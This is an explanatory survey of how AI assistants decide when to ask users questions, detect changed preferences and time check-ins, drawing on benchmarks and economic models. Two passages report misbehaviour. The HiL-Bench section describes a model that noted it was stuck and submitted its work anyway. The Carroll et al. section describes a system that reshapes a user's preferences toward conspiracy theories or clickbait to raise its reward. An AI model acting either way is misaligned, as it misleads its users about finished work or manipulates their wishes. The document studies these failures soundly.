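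When the user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on her corrections. At its largest budget, its questions per conversation fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and the user made 1.3 corrections. The system with the fixed uncertainty level asked more questions, about ten instead of about four, and the user also made two corrections.

Results with another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, showed a weakness in the test. Answering at once beat all the methods that asked questions. When asked about Santa, the model listed the actors from four versions of the film, and the rating program didn't mark it down for the extra ones. Covering every interpretation is a reasonable way to avoid a question when the user only wants a fact, but a learner can't do this when it has to deliver a parcel to one place or decide whether to sell a car.

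The household test is closer to what a learner with a user's belongings has to do. In ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects, the assistant makes breakfast for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried REVOIR with and without examples of other people's preferences in its instructions. These are the results for people whose own preferences were not among the examples or the training data:

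| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| ReflectionDPO, trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks at every opportunity | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Already knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples beat the trained policy by 13 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. For people whose preferences were among the examples, REVOIR scored 58.8% and the trained policy scored 44.1%, but REVOIR had an unfair advantage there because its instructions contained the tested person's own profile.

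The comparison without examples may be more telling, because REVOIR asked two questions and came within about a point of the assistant that asked 22. But its rule for when to ask wasn't much use without a good way of representing what the user might want. The successful version kept a separate probability for each possible preference, such as whether the person likes butter. A version that used the same rule but had to guess at complete sets of preferences satisfied between 33% and 36% of the user's preferences, about the same as ReAct.

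### Where the calculation falls short

Nobody has yet tested REVOIR on people with real requests, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The nine agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where the simulated user rejected the answer. REVOIR still worked when the simulated user declined to answer a fifth of its questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess."

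REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose the delivery robot needs both a locker number and a code to deliver a parcel, and must ask for them separately. A system that assumes it will act right after the next answer will assign almost no value to either question, because neither answer is enough on its own. In the kitchen, REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't ask about anything it came across while cooking.

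A more practical gap is that the penalty for asking a question doesn't depend on what the user is doing at the time, which was the main thing Horvitz wanted to measure. In the film test, a message carried no penalty until it passed a length limit, usually 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. In the kitchen, each question carried a penalty of 0.0005 on a scale where perfect service scores 1. A designer could easily add a penalty that varies with the user's activity to REVOIR, but would first have to work out how large it should be.

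### Do today's agents ask at the right time?

Most deployed assistants make no explicit calculation of this kind. Their designers rely on the model to notice when it should ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a model asked less often when it reasoned for longer. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. At any level above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't get steadily better. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as it already understands it, without checking that understanding. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

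Asking few questions is sometimes right, since a user who can easily correct the assistant may prefer it to try first. To find out whether agents ask when they have to, a tester needs tasks that nobody can complete by guessing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks and makes the instructions of each incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory in three to five places. One database task, for instance, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who gives the missing information if the question is about one of these flaws and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

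Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. When Trinh and colleagues took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. This is a good reason not to make an assistant ask all its questions at the start.

They scored the agents on the share of gaps they asked about (recall) and the share of their questions that were relevant (precision), and combined these into one figure,

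$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is low if either part is low. An agent that finds four gaps out of five by asking fifty questions, of which four are relevant, gets only 14.5%. The pass rates below count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in any of three attempts.

| Model | Database: passed with full instructions | Database: passed when it had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Programming: passed with full instructions | Programming: passed when it had to ask | Programming: Ask-F1 |
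|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The pass rates somewhat understate how well the agents ask, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, would find all four in a typical task only 14% of the time. Even so, every model asked about fewer than half of the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues think the models' general knowledge of programming gives them a plausible guess for almost anything, so they don't notice that they are guessing.

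The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, and being able to ask barely changed what they did. Claude often did notice, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to poor alignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Making the model better at detecting its own uncertainty wouldn't fix those failures, because Claude had already recognized that it was stuck.

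An earlier benchmark, *Ambig-SWE*, also separates these abilities. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from programming problems and tested whether agents noticed, asked a useful question, and made good use of the answer. When the agents interacted with the user, they performed up to 74% better than without interaction, so the answers were valuable and the agents could use them.

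Training can teach a model to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and passed more of the 30 held-out tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had less success. The model they trained to ask about ambiguous questions scored lower than one that answered immediately. Their training rewarded questions that made a particular reference answer more likely, but such questions may not lead to a better answer.

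Newer models seem to do much better than those of April 2026. On a later leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. All three scores are higher than both the best April pass rate for agents that had to ask and the best April Ask-F1 score.

A high score on this benchmark still wouldn't show that an agent can judge whether a question is worth asking. Trinh and colleagues designed every gap so that the agent must fill it to succeed, so any question that removes real uncertainty is worth asking. The simulated colleague always replies immediately and correctly, so $p$ and $q$ are both 1. Every task has at least three gaps, so the agent never faces a task where it should ask nothing. An agent could learn to ask about everything it doesn't know, score well, and then pester a user with questions whose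 answers make no difference.

### Questions the user can't judge

So far we have treated $q$, the chance that the user's answer is right, as fixed for each user, but it also depends on the question. A programmer can check a three-line change in a minute. If an assistant proposes to rewrite half of her program, she may reject the rewrite because she doesn't want to read it all.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects an assistant's proposals. She accepts with probability

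$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa(\Delta V - \rho\, g(d))}}$$

where $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal would make things for her, $d$ is the size of the change, $g(d)$ is how much harder a change of that size is to check, $\rho$ is how much that difficulty puts her off, and $\kappa$ is how decisively she responds. In one of their illustrations, $\Delta V$ equals $d$, the difficulty rises with the square of $d$, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1. She then accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time and a change of size 2 half the time. A change of size 4 would be worth four times as much to her as the smallest one, but she accepts it only 2% of the time.

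A learner that treats every refusal as evidence about her wishes will conclude that she dislikes the large change, when she would in fact welcome it. To avoid this mistake, it has to estimate $\rho$ as well as her preferences. Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposals that reveal most about $\rho$ are ones she will probably reject. In the illustration, the most informative change has a size of about 3, which she would accept about 17% of the time. An assistant that only makes proposals it expects her to accept therefore learns slowly how much she can handle. In their simulations, a planner that looked two proposals ahead did better than simpler ones when the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle. They haven't tried the planner with people, who might object to proposals made mainly to find out how much they can take in.

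Another way to raise $q$ is to ask only easy questions. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) had a robot driver ask people to choose between two actions, such as changing lanes and slowing down, whereas many earlier systems had asked people to demonstrate the whole task. The robot asked only when the value of information passed a set threshold. In simulation, it drove better and asked fewer questions than a robot that asked whenever it was uncertain, and people in a user study preferred its questions. But Myers and colleagues chose the threshold to produce a suitable number of questions, so it didn't measure how much an interruption burdened the person answering.

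An easy question can still get a wrong answer. If the learner phones at four in the morning to ask whether to sell the car for 120,000 dollars, a user who went to bed before the crash will probably say yes. Like the learner, she is judging the offer by yesterday's prices. She would probably say no if the learner told her that the offer was just enough to buy another car like hers.

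## Notice that preferences or prices have changed

The learner with the car would have a reason to ask if it thought there was even a small chance of an overnight crash, but something has to prompt it to consider that possibility. The user's behaviour can do this while she is awake, but while she sleeps the learner has to rely on prices, bids and its own plans.

### Four reasons a preference model stops fitting

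Suppose a learner books dinner at the same restaurant every Friday, and one Friday the user cancels. The cancellation could have any of four causes, and each needs a different fix.

| What happened | At the restaurant | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed, and with it the worth of a means | A new cook has made the food worse | Keep what it knows about her tastes and look for another restaurant |
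| Her aims changed | She has decided to stop eating meat | Replace the old preference and ask what else follows from the new one |
| Her circumstances changed | Her parents are visiting and can't manage the stairs | Keep the old preference and record when it applies |
| The model was always wrong | She never liked the place, and went because a colleague chose it | Reinterpret the old bookings |

The learner should delete the old preference only if the user's aims have changed. If her parents are visiting, she will want her usual table back when they leave. If its model of her was always wrong, the old bookings are still good evidence, but the learner misread them.

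The learner can work out part of this from the timing of her choices. If a single new model explains her choices both before and after the cancellation, the old model was probably wrong from the start. If the learner needs separate models for the earlier and later choices, something changed in between. To tell whether that change is lasting or temporary, the learner has to either keep observing her choices or ask her.

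A preference can be worth keeping on record after the user withdraws it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory whose entries state what the user prefers, where the preference applies and whether it still holds. In one test, an agent had to avoid three answers that each relied on a withdrawn preference in different words. It recognised all three because the preference was still on record and marked as withdrawn.

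Some kinds of preference change faster than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. It cites evidence that hunger or scarcity changes what people want from moment to moment, while values are relatively persistent. Psychologists have also found that when circumstances change, people often keep a goal and switch to another way of reaching it. So when a user's choices change overnight, the learner should suspect a change in the world or her circumstances before it concludes that her values have changed.

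A user's behaviour can also change because she is still finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone trying different ways to arrange her desk with a robot's help. The robot observes what she asks for but not how much she enjoys it. If it treats her as already knowing her preferences, it might just repeat her most frequent request. The paper proves that when the user always picks whatever has looked best so far, this robot can keep them on a worse arrangement forever. A robot designed to account for her experimenting would show her arrangements she hasn't tried.

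### Counting overrides

The simplest evidence of change is that the user overrides the learner more often than she used to. One override means little, so the learner needs a rule for adding them up. It can use the cumulative-sum test, which factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment.

Suppose the user normally overrides 5% of the learner's decisions, and would override 30% after a change. An override is then six times as likely after a change as before it. The test adds the natural logarithm of that ratio for each override, and does the same for each acceptance:

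$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.05} = 1.79 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.95} = -0.31$$

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. Without that floor, a year of acceptances would make the sum so negative that the learner would ignore dozens of overrides.

With the alarm set at 4, two overrides in a row bring the sum to 3.58, and a third brings it to 5.38, which trips the alarm. Three overrides with up to four acceptances scattered among them also trip it. On average, the alarm sounds about 12 decisions after a change. When nothing has changed, it sounds about once in 600 decisions. A learner that makes ten decisions a day would detect a change in just over a day and raise a false alarm about every two months. A learner that makes one decision a week would take about twelve weeks to detect a change.

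The test's sum tends to rise only if the user overrides more than about 15% of decisions, so the test can miss a change that raises the rate from 5% to 10% for a long time. If she never checks what the learner has done, the test can't distinguish her silence from acceptance. The alarm also doesn't identify which of the four causes is at work, so it is best used as a reason to ask the user a question.

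The size of each error carries information that a count of overrides leaves out. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, built a system that predicts how a user will rate a response and keeps a running average of its errors for each user:

$$\text{new average} = 0.3 \times \text{old average} + 0.7 \times \text{latest error}$$

If the errors have averaged 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the next one is 0.6, the average rises to 0.435. The system then experiments more with that user. It also becomes less certain about the features of the response that it misjudged, but keeps its other beliefs about her. If she used to want short answers and now wants long ones, the system has no reason to relearn whether she likes formal language.

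Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models, after artificially changing some users' preferences. With moderate change, their system scored 4 points higher than one that always chose the response with the highest predicted rating. When preferences were stable, the two systems performed equally well. Methods that forgot everything at the same rate did 3 to 10 points worse. Models that had stopped learning scored 0.480, which was worse than the 0.537 from picking at random.

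A single unusual rating is enough to trigger this method, so it suits a learner whose experiments do little harm. A poor choice of response wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but the learner can't experiment with decisions such as selling her car.

### Agents whose users change their minds

A learner that asks whenever it is unsure might seem able to manage without an alarm. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who wanted help around the house, such as fetching a favourite drink, or with choosing products online. Each agent learned the users' preferences and took a test. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and gave it a second test. These are the shares of test tasks that each agent got right:

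| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Takes corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could ask questions but not take corrections ended up doing worse than the agent with no memory. Its notes from the first round looked clear, so it kept acting on them without asking. The same design recovered much better in the shopping tasks, so stale notes aren't always this harmful. Agents that took corrections did well in both sets of tasks.

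Liang and colleagues also prove a general result for a user whose preferences switch $K$ times over $T$ tasks and an agent that never sees a task as ambiguous. The agent's expected mistakes grow in proportion to $T$ if it never learns from feedback after acting, but it makes at most about $K$ mistakes if it updates after its first mistake following each switch. With five switches in a thousand tasks, that could mean about five mistakes instead of hundreds.

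That result is less reassuring for the car's owner, because it counts every mistake equally, and one mistake per switch is too many if the mistake is an irreversible sale. But the proof assumes that nothing the agent sees before acting reveals the switch. A currency crash leaves plenty of evidence, so the agent may be able to notice it without making a mistake first.

Even with feedback, agents can be slow to detect that a user's preferences have changed. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a teaching assistant whose students switched partway through a lesson from preferring direct teaching to preferring interactive teaching, or the reverse. The assistant changed to the matching style at the first opportunity in 39.8% of 1,000 dialogues, but never did in 33.8%. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews lagged behind a gradual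 change in the user's interests because it got feedback only after each summary.

Agents that stop trying alternatives have the most trouble when preferences change. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment that redrew every user's preferences at random after 250 rounds. Two agents that relied on how often each choice had worked became less accurate, one falling from 33.5% to 17.9% and the other from 42.2% to 29.6%. An agent that kept exploring adapted to the new preferences in the remaining rounds.

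Noticing a change is useful only if the assistant then behaves differently. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people which reply they preferred when an earlier preference still held, had become uncertain, or had been replaced by a new one.

| What the assistant does | Preference still stands | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
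|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Changes course | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly didn't want the assistant to act on a doubtful preference, but they disagreed about what it should do instead. Even after a revision, almost as many wanted it to check as wanted it to change what it was doing.

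Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly kept acting on the user's old preference. This was the main strategy in 59% of their replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. But when choosing from four candidate replies, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one more than 80% of the time in both situations. When told which strategy to use, they carried it out 95% of the time. Prompts that explained the strategies or supplied the user's preference history didn't reliably help, but training the models to choose between strategies did.

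### Signals while the user sleeps

None of these methods helps when the user isn't there to override or correct anything, such as at four in the morning. The learner can still check whether its preference model was built for the current situation.

**The bid is outside the range it learned from.** If every bid for a similar car has been between 10,000 and 14,000 dollars, the learner has no experience of bids of 120,000. Many systems, including the one Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy built, measure this with

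$$\sigma = \sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$$

where $g$ is a list of numbers that describes the case at hand and $A$ summarises the cases the learner has seen. Suppose $g$ contains only the size of the bid, with an ordinary bid counting as 1, and $A$ starts at 1. Before the learner has seen any bids, $\sigma$ for an ordinary bid is 1. After 99 ordinary bids it falls to 0.1. A bid ten times as large brings it back up to 1, as if the learner had never seen a bid. A neural network may describe large bids in a way that hides the difference, so designers should also check the raw figures. And $\sigma$ can't reveal that the user has changed her mind about ordinary bids. It would stay at 0.1.

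**Several preference models give different answers.** The learner knows that the user wanted 20,000 dollars for her car when similar cars sold for 12,000. One model might set her price at 20,000 dollars and another at five-thirds of the market price. Both fit her past choices. If similar cars now sell for 120,000, the first model implies that the learner should sell, and the second implies that it should hold out for 200,000. This difference is a good reason to ask her, but it appears only if the designers included models that differ in the right way, because ten copies of the first model would all give the same wrong answer.

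**The plan looks too profitable.** Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance on any night that someone really offers ten times the normal price, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the currency has crashed or the price data are faulty. If a crash or faulty data would almost certainly produce such a bid, the odds are about a hundred to one that something is wrong. These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever crashes and data faults are much more common than genuine offers this high. The learner could be more certain if it also checked the bids for other household items, because a collector might overpay for one car but not for the sofa and the lawnmower as well.

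**A fact behind the value has changed.** The learner could store the reasons for a value along with the value itself. For example, it could record "20,000 dollars, when a similar car cost 12,000" rather than just "20,000 dollars". If the price of a similar car then changes, the value needs to be checked again.

Current assistants are poor at working out such connections themselves. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a new fact undermines an old one without contradicting it. For example, a user says she cycles to work and months later mentions that she has broken her leg. The researchers asked assistants whether she still cycles, made a request that assumed she does, and asked for a commuting plan without mentioning either fact.

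The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was highest, at 92%, when both facts concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, and it was asked directly whether the old one still held. It was right only 14% of the time when the new fact affected the old one indirectly, as the broken leg does, and the request was worded as if the old fact still held. The learner in the car example is in a similar position, since it could easily take a bid of 120,000 at face value and assume that a dollar is worth what it was before. The test used models from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

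Chao and colleagues then built a memory that checks related entries whenever it receives a new fact. It either keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown, and it prevents the assistant from relying on stale or unknown entries. This raised a small model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came from recognising outdated facts and resisting questions that assumed them. When the model had to make a plan without any hint that something had changed, it succeeded in 32% of direct cases and 43% of indirect ones, and Gemini did better on both.

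### When every price rises together

The learner can infer from these signals that something is wrong with its figure of 20,000 dollars. To correct it, the learner should compare a range of prices with their levels on the day it learned the figure. If bread, bus fares, rents and used cars all cost ten times as much, the dollar has lost nine-tenths of its value. The learner then multiplies the user's reserve price by ten to get 200,000 dollars. The bid of 120,000 is too low, just as 12,000 was the day before, so there is no sale.

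If only used cars have become more expensive, the learner shouldn't apply the same correction. A bid of 120,000 now buys ten times as much bread as the old bids did. The user might be delighted to sell, or she might object that replacing the car would cost 120,000. She has never faced this choice, so the learner has to ask her.

Many real cases fall in between. Suppose rents have risen fourfold, bread eightfold and imported goods fifteenfold. The user's reserve price could now be anywhere from $80,000 to $300,000, depending on which goods matter to her. The learner can reject a bid of $60,000, which is below that range, but it should ask her about a bid of $120,000.

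An overnight crash will probably look like one of these mixed cases at first. Landlords change rents once a year, and shops won't have changed the price of bread by four in the morning, but currency markets and online auctions react much sooner. A learner that waited for the official monthly price index would sell the car long before the index moved, so it should also watch exchange rates and treat a large change as a reason to doubt every value it has stored in dollars.

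Indexing also assumes that the user is as well off as before. If she had 50,000 dollars in the bank, her savings now buy what 5,000 used to, and she may need cash badly enough to accept less for the car. A learner that sticks to 200,000 dollars would then keep a car she wanted to sell. But she can still sell it in the morning, when bids will probably have kept up with other prices.

### What the car is for

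If every price, wage and bank balance rises tenfold, the user can afford exactly what she could before, whatever she ultimately wants. The learner can therefore use indexing to correct her reserve price for the car without knowing why she values it. In this special case, indexing avoids Wei Dai's doubt that a narrow learner could revalue resources without a rough idea of what they were for.

When relative prices change, how much a good's value to the user changes depends on why she values it. Suppose the price of petrol triples and nothing else changes. If the user keeps her car to drive to work, it is now worth less to her. If she keeps it because it belonged to her father and rarely drives it, its worth has hardly changed. She may have refused the same offers for the car in either case, so a learner that has seen only those refusals can't tell whether to lower its estimate of the car's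 value. Dai's doubt seems right for such a learner.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests that a system might explain many of a person's values as means to more basic ones, just as it can explain her actions by her goals and beliefs. A learner that inferred that she values her car because she needs to get to work could predict how she would respond to higher petrol prices, a new railway station or a job closer to home.

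The learner could value the petrol by tracing it back one step, without tracing every value to her ultimate ends. A larger shock can require more steps. If the crash also bankrupts her employer, the learner needs to know why she had the job before it can tell what the car is worth to her. Marklund and colleagues showed that choices alone often don't separate means from ends, so the learner may have to ask for her reasons as well as her prices.

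### When the learner can change the user

In the devalued-dollar example, the sale is clearly a mistake, because the user would have rejected it yesterday and would reject it today if she understood it. But when a user's aims change, she may judge the same act differently than she did before, and evidence about her past and present aims cannot settle which judgement the learner should follow.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic-reward decision problem. It has states of the world $s$, actions $a$, and states of mind $\theta$, which include the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A transition rule

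$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind. Because the learner's action $a_t$ appears in this rule, the learner can change what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the user might come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now never wants to see them, and he gives the first one a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one +100. If the system maximises the reward Bob gives at each moment, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any period longer than two steps, converting him is the best plan by this measure.

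Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. This approach can also make someone miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

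Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only one step ahead may have no reason to convert Bob, but it will serve clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious option allows a policy only if every reward function the user might have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system could then only do nothing. These results assume that the system already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so a lack of information doesn't explain them. But the examples are small and invented, and the researchers point out that people generally manage to help friends whose preferences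 change, without any theory of how to do so.

Designers should use the alarm that counts overrides to trigger questions, and keep it out of the learner's reward. The alarm measures how often the user and the learner disagree, and the learner can reduce disagreement either by learning what the user wants or by changing what the user wants. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, for example, he no longer overrides anything, and the sum stays at zero. Training a learner to keep the sum low therefore rewards both learning preferences and changing them. Designers should also word the questions carefully. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research which found that the wording of a question can change the preference it is meant to measure.

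## Set how often to check in when nothing seems wrong

An alarm that counts overrides can miss small changes in the user's preferences, and it doesn't work if she has stopped checking what the learner does. Her behaviour also won't show a change in a preference that the learner hasn't yet had to act on.

Sometimes a user mentions the cause of a change but not the change itself. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct advice but never says so to her assistant. Li and colleagues tested 25 language models on multiple-choice questions about simulated users, each with six months of conversation. The best model got 52.8% right, and all 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't. The test is hard by design, because it includes only questions that five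 models had got wrong without the conversations. But on 200 of the changed preferences, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored just 27% and 58% even when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised those scores by 22 and 11 percentage points.

A learner can get that sentence by asking for it. If nothing prompts the question, it needs a timetable.

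### The square-root rule

Suppose the learner orders the user's groceries, and the weekly amount she would like to spend drifts as a random walk, moving up or down by about 2 dollars each day, independently of earlier moves. Because the moves partly cancel, the expected square of the gap between her ideal and the learner's figure grows by $2^2 = 4$ a day. If a gap of $x$ dollars costs her $0.01x^2$ dollars a day, an error of 1 dollar costs her 1 cent a day and an error of 10 dollars costs her 1 dollar a day. Her expected daily loss is then zero just after she answers and grows by $g = 0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$ dollars each day after that.

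If the learner asks every $T$ days, the expected loss between two answers is

$$\int_0^T g\,t\,dt = \frac{gT^2}{2}$$

Each question also costs her $c$ in time and attention. The average cost per day is therefore

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}$$

Asking less often lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, $-c/T^2 + g/2$, is zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{g}}$$

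With $c$ = 2 dollars and $g$ = 0.04, the learner should ask every 10 days.

| Days between questions | Cost of asking, per day | Cost of drift, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $0.02 | $2.02 |
| 5 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| 20 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| 40 | $0.05 | $0.80 | $0.85 |

If drift becomes a hundred times as costly, the learner should ask every day, and the average cost rises tenfold to 4 dollars a day.

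The table also shows that the timetable needn't be exact. Asking twice or half as often as the rule recommends raises the total by only 25%. Because the rule uses the square root of $g$, an estimate of $g$ that is up to four times too high or too low raises the total by no more than 25%. The learner can estimate $g$ from past answers. If the user's ideal bill moved by 5, 8 and 6 dollars over three ten-day intervals, the squares of those changes average about 42, or 4.2 a day, which is close to the true figure of 4.

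The burden of a question, $c$, is harder to measure and depends on the person. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which how people responded to being asked varied more between users than between tasks. A designer should therefore set $c$ for each user, so that someone who finds questions four times as burdensome gets half as many.

### What economists say about costly looking

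Economists derived the same rule for firms. Reis (2006), in *Inattentive Producers*, showed that a producer who has to pay to acquire, absorb and process information rationally ignores the news between occasional updates. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal Price Setting with Observation and Menu Costs*, assume that a firm's ideal price follows a random walk with variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. The firm loses $B$ times the square of the gap between its actual and ideal price, and pays $\varphi$ each time it checks the ideal price. If changing the price is free, the ideal price has no trend, and the firm weighs future and present costs equally, it should check every $\sqrt{2\varphi/(B\sigma^2)}$ units of time. This is the grocery rule with $c = \varphi$ and $g = B\sigma^2$.

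These economists were not writing about AI systems. Applying their formula to a value-learning AI assumes that a user's preference behaves like an ideal price and that her answer measures it without error. Both assumptions can fail.

If the ideal price rises at a known rate, a firm that can adjust its price freely between looks can raise it at the same rate, and the formula for how often to look stays the same. Similarly, a learner should adjust the grocery budget for ordinary inflation without asking and save its questions for changes it can't predict.

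Alvarez and colleagues then add a menu cost, a fixed cost of changing the price. After each look, the firm now changes its price only if the gap is large enough. Suppose the grocer charges 6 dollars to alter a standing order. By their approximate formulas, the learner should wait about 15 days after each change before asking again, and should alter the order only if it is off by more than about 6 dollars. If it finds a smaller gap $x$, it should leave the order alone and ask again $(x/\sigma)^2$ days sooner, because the order is now more likely to drift past the limit. With a gap of 4 dollars and daily moves of 2, that is four days sooner.

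A check-in that changes nothing isn't necessarily wasted. In the surveys that Alvarez and colleagues collected, the median euro-area firm reviewed its price a little under three times a year and changed it once a year. The surveys measured both frequencies roughly, but in almost every industry firms reviewed prices more often than they changed them. Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2011) point out in the published version that a firm may review its price rarely because changing it is expensive, even if reviewing it is cheap. Likewise, a learner has less reason to ask when its arrangements are hard to change, because fewer answers would lead it to act differently.

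### If somebody can see the drift

An AI that asks on a timetable doesn't use what it observes between questions to decide when to ask next. In *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017) study a sensor that can watch a randomly drifting signal continuously but can send only a limited number of readings to a distant estimator. The estimator uses the last reading until the next one arrives. They prove that the sensor should send a reading once the signal has moved a fixed distance since the last one. When readings are rare or arrive quickly, this rule's average squared error is a third of the best timetable's for the same number of readings.

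In the grocery example, a rule like this would cut the cost of drift from $gT/2$ to $gT/6$. The best average interval would then be $\sqrt{6c/g}$, or about 17 days, and the total cost would fall from 40 to 23 cents a day. The learner would ask whenever its figure was off by about 8 dollars.

However, the learner can't see how wrong its figure is. The user is in the sensor's position, and she would have to notice that her wishes had changed and say so. Sun and colleagues also show that when the sampler can't see the signal, the problem becomes keeping the latest reading as fresh as possible, and the best policy depends only on elapsed time. A timetable is therefore the best choice for a learner that gets no information between answers. A learner that also sees prices and overrides can combine the two methods by asking when an alarm sounds or when the next check-in is due, whichever comes first,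 and restarting the clock after each answer.

Reis (2006), in *Inattentive Consumers*, suggests a similar division. In his model, people's spending responds late to ordinary surprises, but neither extraordinary events nor predictable ones have this delayed effect. Presumably people attend to the extraordinary ones at once and have already planned for the predictable ones. A learner could use scheduled check-ins for ordinary drift, alarms for shocks, and calendar entries for known dates such as the end of a lease.

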